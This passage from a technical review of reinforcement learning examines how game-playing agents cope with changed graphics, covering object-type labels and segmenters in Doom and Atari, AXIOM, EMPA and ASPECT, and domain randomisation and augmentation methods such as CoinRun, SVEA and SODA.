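An agent can learn a shortcut from the positions of objects as easily as from their colours. Blüml and colleagues checked for the Pong shortcut, in which agents watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, by stopping the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. All six kinds of agent had won the original game by the maximum of 21 points. These are their average scores against the stationary opponent:

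| Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 12.4 | −21.0 |

The list agents lost every point, so a clean description of the objects did not stop them from using the wrong one. The masks helped a good deal, which Blüml and colleagues attribute to the convolutional network's bias towards things that are near each other, since the ball is right beside the agent's paddle when it bounces. The results for masks are uncertain, though, as the 95 per cent interval for planes runs from −1 to 20. Nearness also can't be the whole explanation, because pixel agents use a convolutional network too.

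Nearly all the agents failed when the rules changed. When the researchers stopped the cars in Freeway, average scores fell from above 30 to between 0 and 8 for every form of input. An agent that can identify a car doesn't necessarily know what to do when cars behave differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with planes scored 7,188 on the first maze, more than twice the pixel agents' score, but only 264 on the second.

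### Where the labels come from

These successes depend on something recognising the objects after the game changes its look. If a segmenter does this instead of the policy, it may also fail when the textures are new. The segmenter and the policy together are still a policy that acts on pixels, so the transfer condition requires the segmenter to handle new textures.

Most of the experiments above don't test this objection, because their labels didn't depend on a network that had to recognise redrawn objects. Badreddine and Spranger adjusted the type information to suit each version of the game. Davidson and Lake used colour rules that they had written for Frostbite. Blüml and colleagues used OCAtari, which finds objects either by searching the picture for the game's fixed colours or by reading their positions from the emulator's memory. The colour search would lose an object once it was recoloured,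 but the memory method doesn't use the picture, so new colours don't affect it. The nearly unchanged scores in the recolouring tests suggest that the agents' labels came from the emulator's memory.

Finding objects from the picture alone is hard even in Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues compared the memory method with SPOC and SPACE, two neural networks that discover objects without labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. Over seven games, the memory method averaged 94, SPOC 77 and SPACE 31. Many Atari objects are only a few pixels in size, which gives a network little information for detecting them.

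### A Doom deathmatch with new walls

Huang's study, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, is more informative because it compares perfect labels with labels from a trained segmenter. The agents play Doom against eight computer-controlled opponents and are scored by the number of kills, or frags, they make in two and a half minutes. ViZDoom can correctly label nearly every pixel, and Huang grouped the labels into 13 types, including wall, floor or ceiling, shotgun, first-aid kit, living player and dead player.

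Huang trained PPO agents on one map with three main kinds of input: the colour image, the labels alone, or both. The agents always trained with perfect labels. In the tests, the labels came either from ViZDoom or from DeepLabV3, a segmentation network that Huang had trained on about 247,000 frames from the same map. Each result is an average over 400 games.

On the original map, the agent given the colour image averaged 15.2 frags. Agents given only labels averaged 15.2 with perfect labels and 15.0 with labels from the learned segmenter. Agents given both the image and labels averaged 19.3 and 19.2, respectively.

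Huang then changed the wall textures. The agent with only the colour image lost 11 per cent of its frags. The agent with both image and labels lost 1 per cent with perfect labels and 5 per cent with the segmenter's labels. The segmenter's mistakes hurt performance, but the agent that used it still did much better than the one without labels, with roughly 18 frags against 13.5.

When Huang also added moss to the floor, the image-only agent's average was the same as with the wall change alone, although its better games became slightly worse. The agent with perfect labels fell almost to the level of the one with the segmenter. Moss can't alter perfect labels, so this drop must have come from the colour image, which the agent also used. Huang suggests that the image had helped the agent locate items on the ground.

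The direct test of object-type abstraction would be an agent that receives only labels, but Huang doesn't report how many frags that agent scored with altered textures. With perfect labels, the new textures wouldn't have changed the agent's input, so they couldn't have affected its play. The result is harder to predict with labels from the segmenter.

The new textures were also quite mild. Huang calls the floor change subtle to a human eye and warns that we can't draw a valid conclusion without more tests on other textures. Each figure also comes from a single agent, the best from a search over learning rates, so some of the difference between 11 and 5 per cent may be due to the particular agents.

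### How the segmenter failed

Huang measured the segmenter separately, using intersection over union. For each object type, this is the area that the prediction and the true label share, divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Type | Original textures | New walls | New walls and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.717 |
| Wall | 0.979 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
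| Floor or ceiling | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Living player | 0.753 | 0.622 | 0.607 |
| Teleport fog | 0.703 | 0.526 | 0.341 |
| Bullet puff | 0.326 | 0.155 | 0.085 |

The segmenter still recognised the repainted walls and floor almost perfectly, but it did worse on the things in front of them, including the opponents that the agent has to shoot. An overall score could easily hide this, since walls and floor fill most of the picture.

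Such errors lowered the scores of an agent that sees only labels, especially on maps with unfamiliar layouts. On the training map, replacing perfect labels with the segmenter's cut the average score by only about 1 per cent. The score fell by 9 per cent on an unfamiliar open map with constant fighting, and by 14 per cent, from 9.1 to 7.8 frags, on an unfamiliar map with many corridors. Huang attributes part of the loss in the corridors to specific labelling errors. The segmenter often failed to identify shotguns, which left the agent with a weaker weapon, and it identified dead players poorly, so the agent wasted ammunition on them.

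Giving the agent the labels from four successive observations made it less sensitive to these errors. On the open map, the segmenter then reduced its performance by 3 per cent instead of 9. A mistake in one frame may matter less when the frames before it are labelled correctly, although the agent with four frames also had a larger network.

### What a separate segmenter changes

The objection is therefore correct, but it matters less if the segmenter is easier to make robust than the policy. There are reasons to expect this. The segmenter learns from images in which every pixel is labelled, while the policy gets only one reward number per step. The segmenter can also learn from images unrelated to the game. Huang's started with weights trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers can check the segmenter's labels on a few redrawn scenes before the agent plays, and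 can retrain it without changing the policy.

However, labels from a single version of a game leave the same ambiguity as a reward does. If every labelled enemy is a blue rectangle, the segmenter may learn to find only blue rectangles. Only images in which enemies look different can resolve this.

Some new textures are hard for any segmenter, because an object that looks enough like something else can't be typed by its appearance. In one test from *SegDAC*, a 2025 study of visual generalisation that uses segmented objects, the hardest texture for a cube has green dots that resemble the target.

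The list of types can also be incomplete. Huang's program labels any object outside the 13 types as floor or ceiling. If a designer added a monster with a new name, even the supposedly perfect labels would mark it as floor or ceiling, and an agent that saw only the labels would walk into it. To prevent this, someone has to classify the monster as an enemy. *ASPECT* (2026) uses a language model for this kind of decision, matching an unfamiliar object to one the agent already knows.

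The labels also have practical drawbacks. Huang could get them from the game engine, but a robot's camera doesn't provide them, so people would have to label the images by hand or build a simulator that labels them. Running the segmenter also halved the speed of Huang's agents.

### When appearance carries information

Types are meant to discard irrelevant appearance, but the player sometimes needs an object's appearance to decide what to do. In Frostbite, an ice floe is white until the player visits it and then turns blue for the rest of the round. The player needs to land on white floes to build the igloo. Separate types for visited and unvisited floes would preserve this distinction, which a single type would hide. The colour of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man matters in the same way.

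Agents can sometimes use other frames to recover information that one frame lacks. In Skiing, the direction the skier faces helps to predict where he will go next. Blüml and colleagues' binary masks hide that direction, but agents that used them scored almost as well as agents that used pixels (about −3,263 compared with −3,204). The agents received four successive frames, so they could infer the direction from the skier's movement.

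An agent may also do well without some information because it has memorised the missing part. Blüml and colleagues' masks leave out the river in River Raid, since OCAtari treats large fixed structures as background. The agents could still learn where the banks were by playing the same course repeatedly, and they scored about as well as pixel agents. When the researchers replaced the course with a straight river of constant width, the scores of agents with masks fell from around 8,000 to between 2,700 and 2,950, while those of pixel agents fell only from 7,849 to 6,689.

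The straight river is a change of layout, so it doesn't test how agents handle new artwork. But it does show that a good score in the original game doesn't prove that a description contains everything the agent needs. φ leaves out the banks, so it gives the same description whether the plane is in open water or about to hit land. The agent could tell these situations apart only because it had memorized the course.

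## Assigning a type to an object that looks new

Object types help in a game with changed graphics only if every object is assigned the right type. A segmenter identifies objects by appearance, so it may mislabel a sprite unlike any in its training data. The agent then needs other evidence, which it can get by watching what the object does or by touching it. A language model may also provide information about things with the object's name. Some networks learn to pick out objects without labels, but this does not tell the agent what type each object is.

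### Learning how each kind of object behaves

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that learns simple video games in 10,000 steps without a neural network. The agent models how objects look separately from how they behave, which makes it fairly easy to see where new artwork causes problems.

AXIOM first groups the pixels of each frame into slots, ideally one per object. A slot records the object's position, its colour and its horizontal and vertical extent. AXIOM then sorts the slots into identities using five numbers, three for colour and two for extent. For each existing identity c, it computes ℓ_c, the expected log-probability of those five numbers. The object joins the best-fitting identity if

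ℓ_c ≥ ln p₀ + ln α,

where p₀ is the probability under an identity with no members yet, and α is a setting that makes new identities more or less likely. If no identity passes, AXIOM creates a new one, up to a fixed maximum.

All objects share a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left. AXIOM predicts an object's next motion and the next reward from that object's position and identity, the agent's action, and the distance and identity of the nearest object. After a few collisions with rocks, it can predict that the player will lose a point on touching one. It then applies that prediction to every object with the same identity.

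AXIOM doesn't use behaviour to decide which identity an object gets. If two monsters act the same way but have very different colours, AXIOM gives them two identities and has to learn the behaviour twice.

The researchers tested this in ten games by changing the artwork at step 5,000. They either recoloured all the sprites and the background or turned square sprites into circles and triangles. The agents kept learning after the change, so these were not zero-shot evaluations.

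New shapes did little harm because AXIOM matched them to the existing identities. Its crude description of shape probably helped, since the pixels of a circle are spread only about 13 per cent less widely along either axis than those of a square of the same width.

New colours often lowered AXIOM's rewards for a while. In Explode, the player catches bombs that a bomber drops from the top of the screen. When the player turned blue and the bombs turned pink, AXIOM created new identities for them. It gave the bomber, which turned yellow, the player's old identity. Rewards then recovered. The main text attributes this to AXIOM relearning how the new identities behave, while the appendix attributes it to AXIOM linking them to behaviour it had already learned.

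In a further test, the researchers identified objects by extent alone when the colours changed. The objects in Explode got their old identities back, and the agent's rewards no longer dropped. This did not help in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape, or in Fruits, where fruits and deadly rocks also share a shape. A person also had to decide that colour was the unreliable feature. The researchers suggest that position or movement could help to identify objects, but leave this to future work.

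Two neural-network agents, BBF and DreamerV3, also showed no drop in reward when the shapes changed, and BBF showed none when the colours changed. This is weak evidence that they recognised the objects. In the unaltered version of Hunt, BBF earned 4 points and DreamerV3 earned 6 over the full 10,000 steps, compared with AXIOM's 206, so they had little skill to lose when the change came halfway through. The researchers offer a similar explanation for BBF.

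### Grouping objects by what happens on contact

*Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (Jaiswal and Srivastava, 2024) instead sorts objects by behaviour into five types: the player's character, static objects, moving objects that are good to touch, moving objects that are bad to touch, and things the player fires. The policy receives a short code showing how soon moving objects of each kind will reach the positions around the player. It learns by Q-learning, the method DQN uses, but with a table of values instead of a network.

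The agent also has to work out which object it controls. It first looks for an object that is unique and always on the screen. If several qualify, it presses keys and checks which one moves in response. This check works whatever the objects look like, and it could have picked out the recoloured boxer that caused the Atari agents to fail.

Jaiswal and Srivastava trained agents on the original games and then changed the artwork. The scores are fractions of the maximum, averaged over 20 runs. In the two MyAliens games, they changed only the colours, because the software doesn't allow other sizes.

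| Game | Random play | DQN, original | DQN, new colours and sizes | Categories, original | Categories, new colours and sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyAliens, enemies only | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MyAliens, enemies and food | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.27 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Roadrash | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Space Invaders | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agents that used categories lost almost nothing. DQN never learned the MyAliens games, so its only clear loss is in Space Invaders.

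These scores show that the policy transfers once the categories are right, but not how the agent recovers the categories. The program starts with a list of the objects on screen. Once it has categorised an object, it stores properties such as colour so that it can recognise the object immediately next time. A recoloured object should fail that check, and the paper doesn't explain how the program then assigns it to the right category again.

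In three of the four games, an agent can identify the enemies without touching them, because everything that moves is an enemy except the player and its bullets. In the second MyAliens game, food and enemies fall together, so the agent would have to touch a recoloured object, or see something else that sets it apart, to know which kind it is.

### Planning a contact to learn from it

An agent that explores at random may take a long time to touch the one object it needs to learn about. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that plans how to touch such objects. The approach is called theory-based reinforcement learning because the agent starts with general ideas about objects, physics and goals.

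EMPA receives a symbolic description of the objects and their locations, so it doesn't have to find them in a picture. It infers a short program for the game, which states how each class of object moves, what happens when two classes touch and how the player wins or loses. With ten classes, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible programs. EMPA ranks a candidate program θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | play so far) ∝ P(play so far | θ) × P(θ).

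EMPA always learns the most from contact between objects whose classes it has not yet seen touch, and it will plan a long route to make that contact happen. If a redrawn monster entered the description as a new class, EMPA would have no contact rules for it and would seek out contact with it to learn them.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with people on 90 games. In 79 games, EMPA's learning efficiency, which combines how many levels a player wins and how quickly, was within a factor of ten of people's. Double DQN, a variant of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. When they replaced EMPA's planned contacts with random exploration, it failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in order before earning any reward.

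The same rule can assign a type to a single sprite. Suppose a green blob appears that is either an enemy or a coin, with equal probability. Touching an enemy loses the player points and touching a coin gains them, but other events can change the score at the same moment. So the agent might observe a loss after 90 per cent of contacts with an enemy and 10 per cent of contacts with a coin, and a gain after the rest.

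After one loss, the odds that the blob is an enemy are 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. After a second loss, the odds are 81 to 1, or about 98.8 per cent. Two gains would give the same probability that the blob is a coin. In 18 per cent of cases, the agent would observe one loss and one gain, and would know no more than it did at the start.

This knowledge can be expensive. In the second MyAliens game, dying costs 10 points and a food item earns 1. If contact with the blob has the same values, touching it twice costs an average of 9 points:

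0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 2 = −9.

Avoiding the blob carries no penalty. The two test contacts increase the agent's reward only if the blob is a coin and the agent can then collect more of them. Ignoring mixed and misleading results, the test is worthwhile only if the agent expects more than 18 further blobs. In MyAliens, the first contact with an enemy also kills the player, so the agent can use what it learned only if it remembers the result in the next episode.

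AXIOM's results show a similar drawback. When AXIOM plans, it adds a bonus for actions that should give it new information. In Cross, where the player must cross a busy road, the bonus led the agent to hit cars repeatedly, and its total reward over 10,000 steps averaged −68. Without the bonus, the average was −7, but only because the agent stopped trying to cross after the first few collisions.

### Asking a language model

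*ASPECT* avoids the test contacts by using a language model's general knowledge. Its main example is in MiniWorld, a 3D simulator, where an agent has learned to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball. In the test, the agent has to pick up a yellow toy duck instead.

A program describes the current view in words, including the distance and direction of the duck. A language model receives this caption with descriptions of the old and new tasks, and replaces "yellow duckie" with "blue box" in the caption. An image generator then redraws the view with a box where the duck was. The original policy uses this image to guide the agent to the box, which takes it to the duck.

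The generator gets the layout from an encoder and the objects' identities from the rewritten caption. To keep identities out of the layout, the researchers trained a second network to predict the caption from the encoder's output and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail.

The paper also defines when such a substitution is correct. Let u be the layout of a scene, v the identities in it and Φ the mapping from new identities to familiar ones. The mapping is correct if

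R_new((u, v), a) = R_old((u, Φ(v)), a)

for every layout, identity and action, and if the transition probabilities match in the same way. With a correct mapping and a perfect redrawing, the old policy earns the same return in the new task. The condition concerns what the objects do, but the language model mostly has to judge from what they are called.

The table shows how many times out of 10 the agent picked up the right object, averaged over five random seeds. The retrained agents got 20,000 more training steps in MiniWorld and 50,000 more in MiniGrid, a two-dimensional grid world.

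| Test | Original policy | Briefly retrained | ASPECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWorld: pick up the duck | 2.80 | 8.00 | 8.40 |
| MiniWorld: same, with new walls and floor | 3.20 | 7.60 | 8.80 |
| MiniWorld: pick up the duck, avoid the blue box | 2.80 | 5.60 | 8.40 |
| MiniGrid: pick up a purple box instead of a red ball | 0.00 | 7.20 | 9.40 |

If each seed had ten trials, ASPECT succeeded in 42 of 50 trials in the first test, and the original policy succeeded in 14. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.24 for ASPECT's average score of 8.40, but five whole numbers with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49, so the 0.24 is probably a standard error. Either way, the difference between ASPECT's 8.40 and the original policy's 2.80 is far too large to be chance. Agents retrained until they stopped improving scored a perfect 10 in this test.

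The results are weaker evidence that the language model can infer an object's type than they first seem. The task description already states that the duck is worth picking up, and the captions used the true object types from the simulator. ASPECT scored 8.60 with captions from a vision-language model, but that model also received the object types, and the researchers regenerated or corrected its inaccurate captions.

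In the third test, the blue box had become something to avoid, and this new role was again given in the instruction. The original policy still picked up the box 8.20 times out of 10, while ASPECT did so only 0.20 times, because the language model redescribed it as a green ball.

An object's name can also lead to the wrong match. In another task, an agent had learned to lift light circles and heavy squares without breaking them, and was then given heavy circles and light squares. If it matched the new circles to the old ones, it would use the wrong force. ASPECT lifted 9.60 objects out of 10, compared with 2.80 for the original policy, but ASPECT had text describing how the objects respond to force.

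Without such a hint, a language model could easily assign the wrong type to an enemy that looks like a coin. Misleading pictures like this also slowed people down in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. *ASPECT* acknowledges that a wrong mapping could make the agent do something its user didn't intend. The image generator can also fail, especially in extreme close-ups, and sometimes leaves out the substituted object.

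### Why finding objects does not give them roles

Slots can also come from models more complex than AXIOM's, such as neural networks, which can learn them without labels. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes slots as a set of vectors that each represent a distinct entity. In Slot Attention, a widely used method, the slots compete for the pixels of an image, which encourages each slot to represent one object.

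The reconstruction training doesn't depend on an object's role in the game. A red monster and a blue one need different numbers to reconstruct their pixels, even if both kill the player. A policy trained only on red monsters will therefore receive unfamiliar numbers for a blue one, even if the slots separate every object perfectly.

*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) splits each slot's features into a part that affects how objects move and a part that doesn't. If colour ended up entirely in the second part, a policy that used only the first wouldn't be affected if an object changed colour. But training can't guarantee this. If every enemy in training is red, colour helps to predict which objects will chase the player, so it may end up in the first part.

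Dyn-O predicted future frames more accurately than DreamerV3 in Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. However, *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) points out that Dyn-O's test on new levels measured how good the predicted images looked, not how well an agent played.

Nazirjonov and colleagues measured success in a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. When the objects changed appearance, a planner that used slots did best. Success fell only moderately for a planner with no object structure, built on similar pretrained image features, so the researchers think those features account for most of the robustness. The scene contains one agent, one block and one goal, so the task doesn't require a model to recognise two different-looking objects as the same kind.

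The survival game Crafter does require this. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) made four colour variants of Crafter's trees, cows, zombies and other common objects. They trained agents with the first variant and tested them with the other three. The Crafter score combines how often an agent unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood. The last column gives scores for agents that saw each of the three test variants 1 per cent of the time in training.

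| Agent | Training colours | New colours, never seen | New colours, 1% each in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 10.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Larger convolutional network | 11.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Attention to image patches | 11.1 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Learned slots | 10.7 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

Stanić and colleagues call the last two agents object-centric. With colours they had never seen, neither was clearly better than the larger convolutional network. The patch agent led by 0.3, which is well within the variation between the ten runs. The researchers say that agents in this test rely on chance or on things that haven't changed, such as water.

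The experiments also provide little evidence on whether learned object discovery helps, because the slots worked best when they attended to a fixed grid of patches. In the ordinary game, the agent's score fell from 10.0 to 6.9 when the slots attended to individual pixels instead, and to 7.1 when they competed, as in Slot Attention. Crafter's objects are all the same size, which suits a fixed grid, and Stanić and colleagues suspect that learned slots would be more useful where sizes vary.

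### Guessing first or finding out

The object-centric agents had a clear advantage when they had occasionally seen the new colours in training. The patch agent scored 9.3, against 7.7 for the larger convolutional network. Dividing a scene into objects may therefore help an agent learn from a few examples more than it helps the agent recognise something it has never seen.

An agent could also start with a guess from a language model and correct it through contact. ASPECT doesn't do this, since its language model receives the task and the current scene but not the rewards from earlier contacts. Suppose the green blob is now a gold disc, and the language model gives a 90 per cent probability that it is a coin. If the disc is really an enemy, the first loss lowers that probability to 50 per cent and a second lowers it to 10. An agent that started at 50 per cent would be 90 per cent sure of an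 enemy after one loss, so the agent misled by the disc's appearance needs one more contact to reach the same certainty.

At 10 points per contact, the loss is small if the agent will meet hundreds of discs. If the agent correctly guesses that an object is an enemy, it can avoid touching it at all. If the first contact is fatal and the agent has only one life, it has to rely on the guess.

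## Training on many appearances

An agent trained only on red monsters may not recognise a blue one. Its designers can reduce this problem by randomly varying how the game is drawn throughout training, which is called domain randomisation. If they can't change the renderer, they can alter the finished images instead, which is called data augmentation.

### Why random textures discourage shortcuts

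In domain randomisation, the designers choose a distribution D of appearances and draw a new appearance c from it for each episode. Training then maximises the average

E_{c∼D}[J(π; c)],

where J(π; c) is the expected return of the policy π under appearance c.

Suppose every episode in the Doom room shows a dark monster against a pale wall. An agent that looks for a dark patch and an agent that can find either a dark or a pale monster might both score 75. If half the episodes instead show a pale monster against a dark wall, the first agent might score −240 in those episodes, which lowers its average to −82.5, while the second still averages 75.

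Training pushes an agent to drop a shortcut more strongly when the shortcut fails more often. If 1 per cent of episodes had the pale monster, the agent that looks for dark patches would average 71.85 points, only about 3 fewer than the other agent.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) makes a similar argument about networks that learn from labelled images. Each image depends on relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the correct label doesn't depend on the texture, minimising the average error encourages the network to ignore it. For a game-playing agent, the right action takes the place of the label.

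However, the average doesn't force the agent to learn a general rule, because a network can learn a separate response to each texture if there are only a few. Randomisation also helps only with the things it varies. The Doom agent from the Flat room already ignored the walls and floor, so it would have learned little from new ones and needed to see other monsters instead.

### Random textures in Doom and robotics

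In 2016, Chaplot, Lample and Salakhutdinov trained DQN agents to navigate in ViZDoom with random textures. The agents could then navigate unfamiliar maps with unfamiliar background textures.

*From Video Game to Real Robot* (2019) used 68 textures for Doom's walls, ceilings and floors, and also varied the agent's field of view, its height and the brightness of the image. The researchers tested their agents in Doom with new textures, then tried the best method on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The agents also had to use new controls, so these weren't tests of appearance alone.

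A robotics study gives a better idea of how many textures a network needs. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. All the training images came from a crude simulator that gave every object and surface a random flat colour, gradient or checked pattern. It also varied the lights, the camera position and the number of irrelevant objects. Because the target's colour was random too, the network could recognise it only by size and shape.

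The network's error averaged about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated images. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell considerably when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. Leaving irrelevant objects out of training raised the average error on tables that contained such objects from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. A robot that relied on the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

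The network learned from labelled positions rather than by reinforcement learning, and ordinary planning software moved the robot's arm. Like the segmenter in object-type abstraction, the network had to find objects whatever their texture. Huang's Doom segmenter learned from a single set of textures, and the robotics result suggests that training on many random textures would have made it more reliable.

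### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how agents cope with new levels. They trained each PPO agent for 256 million steps, on either 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited number. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs. The plain network is the three-layer design from the early Atari work.

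| Training levels | Plain network, training | Plain network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents that had mastered 100 levels failed a third of new ones. IMPALA had to train on about 4,000 levels before its score on new levels came within two points of its training score. The plain network's gap was just as small with 16,000 training levels, but partly because it did worse on those levels.

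These figures are weak evidence about how agents handle new artwork, because CoinRun levels differ mainly in layout and contain only a handful of visual patterns. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting even in plain mazes that differ only in size and layout. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of them but only 68 per cent of new ones, and it took about 64,000 training mazes to nearly close the gap. An agent that needs thousands of levels may therefore not need thousands of textures.

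*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with a similar problem. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the generator for these games chooses the artwork, the backgrounds and where objects go, and some games have much more varied artwork than others. In the standard test, agents train on 200 easy levels or 500 hard ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO does significantly worse on new levels in every game, but either the new layouts or the new artwork could be the cause.

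The background tests in *KAGE-Bench* isolate the effect of visual variety. Agents trained against plain black did far worse than those trained with more varied backgrounds. Agents trained on one background picture lost about 10 per cent of their success when shown a new one, while agents trained on three lost none. A few appearances can evidently be enough if the change is as simple as a new background in a platform game.

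### Variety and what the network detects

According to the diversity hypothesis, discussed earlier with the Doom agents' saliency maps, a network tends to develop features people can interpret at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged, and the interpretable features in a well-trained agent detected objects such as coins and buzzsaws. On this view, designers who want a feature that detects enemies in any texture should vary the enemies' textures, not just add more layouts.

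The researchers who proposed the hypothesis trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels and judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were. On average, they rated 20 per cent of features as interpretable with 100 training levels and 84 per cent with 100,000. Over the same range, success on new levels rose from 63 to 99 per cent. The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven.

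They also retrained an agent with randomly generated sprites to try to make its features easier to visualise, but saw no improvement. Their explanation is that an agent can still solve the game by picking out small configurations of pixels. Random artwork may therefore not remove a shortcut if the task doesn't require better features.

### Altering the images instead of the game

Data augmentation needs no access to the renderer. It takes an image the agent has received and applies a random alteration, so the agent learns from several versions of the same scene. These are four common alterations:

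| Alteration | What it does | Changes it resembles | Changes it can't imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shift or crop | Moves or trims the image by a few pixels | A slightly displaced camera | New colours or textures |
| Random convolution | Passes the image through a filter with random weights | A new colour scheme or an image-wide filter | A new pattern on one object |
| Random overlay | Blends in an unrelated photograph | A busy background or uneven lighting | New outlines or a new viewpoint |
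| Frequency masking | Removes some of the fine or coarse detail | Blur, haze or a different surface grain | New outlines or a new viewpoint |

A random convolution applies the same weights across the whole image, so two patches that match before the alteration still match afterwards. It can turn every wall green, but it can't put bricks on a plain wall. A plain rectangle also stays plain except at its edges, so this method wouldn't have shown the Doom agent from the Flat room anything like the detailed default monster.

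Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced random overlay. If o is the image and ε is an unrelated photograph, the altered image is

o′ = (1 − m) o + m ε.

They set m to 0.5 and took the photographs from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes. An overlay gives the plain rectangle some texture but halves the contrast of the original. For example, if a monster pixel is 0.2 and a wall pixel is 0.8, overlaying photograph pixels of 1.0 and 0.4, respectively, turns both into 0.6.

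Frequency masking methods, such as spectrum random masking (SRM), treat an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine grain, and remove some of them at random.

An alteration is safe if it doesn't change the value of any action. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, write this condition as

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s, ν), a),

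where s is the agent's input (a few successive images), a is an action and τ is the alteration with random settings ν. They expect an alteration to help if its random settings are likely to include the change the agent will face.

### Why strong alterations disrupt Q-learning

The target in Q-learning depends on the network's estimates for the next image, so altering that image also alters the target. RAD (Laskin et al., 2020) randomly crops both the current and next images, and DrQ (Kostrikov et al., 2020) shifts both slightly. These small alterations can speed up learning, but most stronger ones slow it down or make it fail.

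Suppose the Doom monster is one step to the left. The next picture is worth 95, and the correct target for moving left is about 93, as before. Now suppose that overlaying a random photograph on the next picture makes the network's estimate 75, 95 or 115, depending on the photograph. The target for the same move is then about 73, 93 or 113.

These errors don't simply cancel out over many updates, because the target uses the highest of several estimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 90, and the photograph independently raises or lowers each estimate by 10. The higher estimate is then 100 three times out of four and 80 otherwise, an average of 95. This overestimate enters the target for the previous step and can spread from there.

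Hansen and colleagues identify this noise in the targets as one cause of instability. They also argue that learning only from altered images makes the task too hard, since agents may struggle to learn it even from clean images.

### SVEA

Their method, SVEA, removes the alterations from the target and keeps clean images in the loss. An update works as follows:

1. Take a stored step of play, made up of the picture s, the action a, the reward r and the next picture s′.
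2. Compute the target from the clean next picture, q = r + γ max Q_target(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′. Q_target is a copy of the network whose weights slowly follow those of the original.
3. Make an altered copy of the current picture, s_aug.
4. Estimate the value of a from both s and s_aug, and adjust the network to bring both estimates closer to q.

The loss is

L = α (Q(s, a) − q)² + β (Q(s_aug, a) − q)²,

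and in most experiments α and β are both 0.5. (The "clean" pictures still have DrQ's small random shifts.) The experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a separate policy alongside the value estimates. The policy learns only from clean pictures, but it benefits from the altered ones because it uses the same encoder.

In the Doom example, the target is 93.05. If the network estimates 90 from the clean picture and 60 from the altered one, the loss is

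L = 0.5 × (90 − 93.05)² + 0.5 × (60 − 93.05)² ≈ 4.65 + 546.15 = 550.8.

Almost all of it comes from the altered picture, so the update mainly teaches the network to give that picture the same value as the clean one. Suppose the method had also altered the next picture, and the network had valued that altered version at 60 instead of 95. The target would have been 58.4, and the update would have pulled both estimates down, away from the correct value.

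Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ on five simulated control tasks, using six kinds of image alteration. SVEA needed less experience to learn in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ can reduce its noise by averaging over several altered copies of each image, but when it did this to learn from as little experience as SVEA, it took about six times as long to run.

### SODA

Hansen and Wang's earlier method, SODA, keeps altered images out of reinforcement learning. SAC learns as usual from ordinary images, with only random crops. After every second update, SODA also trains just the encoder on altered images.

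In this extra step, the encoder and a small network turn the altered image into 100 numbers, from which a predictor produces a vector ẑ. A slowly changing copy of the encoder and small network turns the original image into a vector z*. The loss is

‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖‖².

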